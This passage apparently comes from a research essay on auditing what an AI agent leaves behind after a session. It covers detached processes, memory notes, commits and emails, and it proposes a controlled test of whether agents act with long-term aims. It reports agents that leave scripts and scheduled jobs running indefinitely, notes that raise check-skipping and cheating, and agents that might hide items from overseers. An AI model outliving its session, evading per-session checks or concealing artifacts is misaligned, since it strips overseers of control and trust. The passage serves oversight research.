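| Artifact | On the company's list? | Runs by itself? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job (15) and background server (7) | Yes | Yes | Day 0 |
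| Virtual machine (12) | Yes | Yes | Day 7 |
| Detached child process (8) | No | Yes | Day 30, when somebody restarts the computer |
| Memory note (5), commits (9, 10) and email (19) | Yes | No | No end date |

The company calculates from its list that everything running by itself will have ended after seven days, but the unlisted process runs for 30. On day 8, an employee could check every listed item, find that the virtual machine is gone, and close the case while the process still has 22 days to run.

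If a list of artifacts is incomplete, the estimate of how long a session's effects last can only be too short, because adding an artifact either leaves the latest end time unchanged or moves it later. A company that gets a figure of seven days from a partial list should therefore record "at least seven days". Even an accurate estimate of how many artifacts are missing wouldn't correct the figure, because a single missing process can outlast all the others.

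This argument assumes the listed entries are correct. If the company attributed another employee's server to the session, or entered the wrong end date, its figure could be too high. A planned end date also needs checking afterwards, because automatic deletion can fail.

Restarting the computer may not end the process's effects either. If the process had saved a file on day 29, that file would remain after the restart. If it had added itself to the list of programs that start with the computer, it would start again.

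### Artifacts that matter only when somebody uses them

Dana's memory note does nothing while it sits on the disk, but it can affect the company's work months later if the harness loads it into a new session.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested the extent to which harmless notes can change what agents do. Agents carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and users told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for later sessions. Across five models, 69% to 94% of the notes turned the request into a standing rule.

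The researchers then gave agents simulated high-stakes tasks in fresh sessions, with and without the notes. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases without the notes. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task, even though nobody had intended any harm. The harness loaded every note automatically, so the results show how notes can affect an agent that reads them, but not how often this happens in practice.

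People can't reliably judge a note's risk by reading it. Liang and colleagues rated how broadly the notes were worded, but the ratings did not consistently predict unsafe actions. A note's effect also depended on the model. In a test of cheating on programming tasks, notes from earlier repair work raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5. A note that seems harmless today might cause trouble after the company changes models.

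This is also a problem for safety checks that cover one session at a time. Ding and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which is that an agent is behaving well if its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised. This reasoning holds only if nothing from an earlier session can affect the current one.

Code can also remain in use for a long time. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code for at least five months after developers merged them into 215 open-source projects. Giving each pull request equal weight, they found that later commits had changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines from assistants that developers supervise, such as Copilot and Codex, 38.0% of those from the more autonomous agent Devin, and 34.5% of those written by people. Most of the agents' code was therefore still in place months after the sessions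 that produced it.

Comparisons with human code are less certain. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers analysed Devin's code in 22 ways across projects. Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of these analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for similarities within each project. This uncertainty matters little for an inventory, which needs to record how long the code lasts, not whether it outlasts a person's. Even for that, these figures are only a rough guide, because an unchanged line may never run and an edited one may still do much the same thing.

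Dana's commits are still in an open pull request, so their effects depend on whether somebody merges them. The email's effects depend on the supplier, even after the company cancels the key. For artifacts like these, the company should enter "no end date" and set a date to review them, because a guessed expiry could lead somebody to stop checking too early.

### What a long-lived artifact shows about aims

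A long-lived artifact may be something the agent meant to leave behind, but it can also result from ordinary work or carelessness. This is true even of a process that survives its parent, stays off the list and runs for a month. The agent may have detached it simply because the task seemed to need a process that keeps running.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, chat and a file system. A researcher asked one of them, Ash, to keep updating a file and to monitor it. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but left both scripts running. In another test, two agents instructed to answer each other's messages did so for at least nine days. One also created a scheduled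 job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents' instructions are enough to explain these artifacts, so there is no need to assume a long-term aim. In an earlier test, Ash spent about three minutes checking for changed files and then stopped. *Agents of Chaos* presents individual cases from adversarial testing, so it can't show how often agents leave such processes behind.

You can't tell what an agent was aiming at from its artifacts alone. According to *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. An agent with no interest in the future could therefore have left all 20 of Dana's artifacts, and an agent with long-term aims might clean up carefully to avoid attention.

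Intention also depends on what the agent believed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intended outcomes to include steps towards a desired result but exclude accidental side effects. The log group, which nobody requested, was probably accidental. The detached process is harder to judge because the agent may have known it would keep running.

A controlled comparison would be better evidence. An operator could run the same task many times and vary whether a later session could benefit from what the agent leaves behind. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents carry agreement with a user's claims into later work, has a suitable set-up. It runs two sessions in the same sandbox but never gives the later one the earlier conversation, so only saved files can carry information across.

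To test for aims, the operator would tell the agent in some runs that a later session will use the same environment, and in others that nobody will use it again. In a further set, a later session would follow but the operator would ask the agent to remove everything the task doesn't need. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | No later session | A later session could benefit | Later session, with a request to clean up |
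|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Leaves what the task needs | May add a useful handover note | Keeps what the task needs and reports it |
| Carelessness | Leaves unnecessary items | Leaves them about as often | Removes many of them |
| Intent to help a later session | Rarely leaves unnecessary items | Leaves them more often | May keep or hide some |

Suppose the agent leaves an unneeded access key in place in 20 of 50 runs without a later session and in 21 of 50 with one. The prospect of a later session then probably has little effect on its choice. If the counts were 2 and 30, that prospect would clearly be affecting the agent's choices, though the agent might think the operator wants the next session to have the key. That innocent explanation would be much weaker if the agent kept the key after a clear request to remove it and left it out of its report.

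A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the ability or the training, or by chance. An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently in ordinary work.
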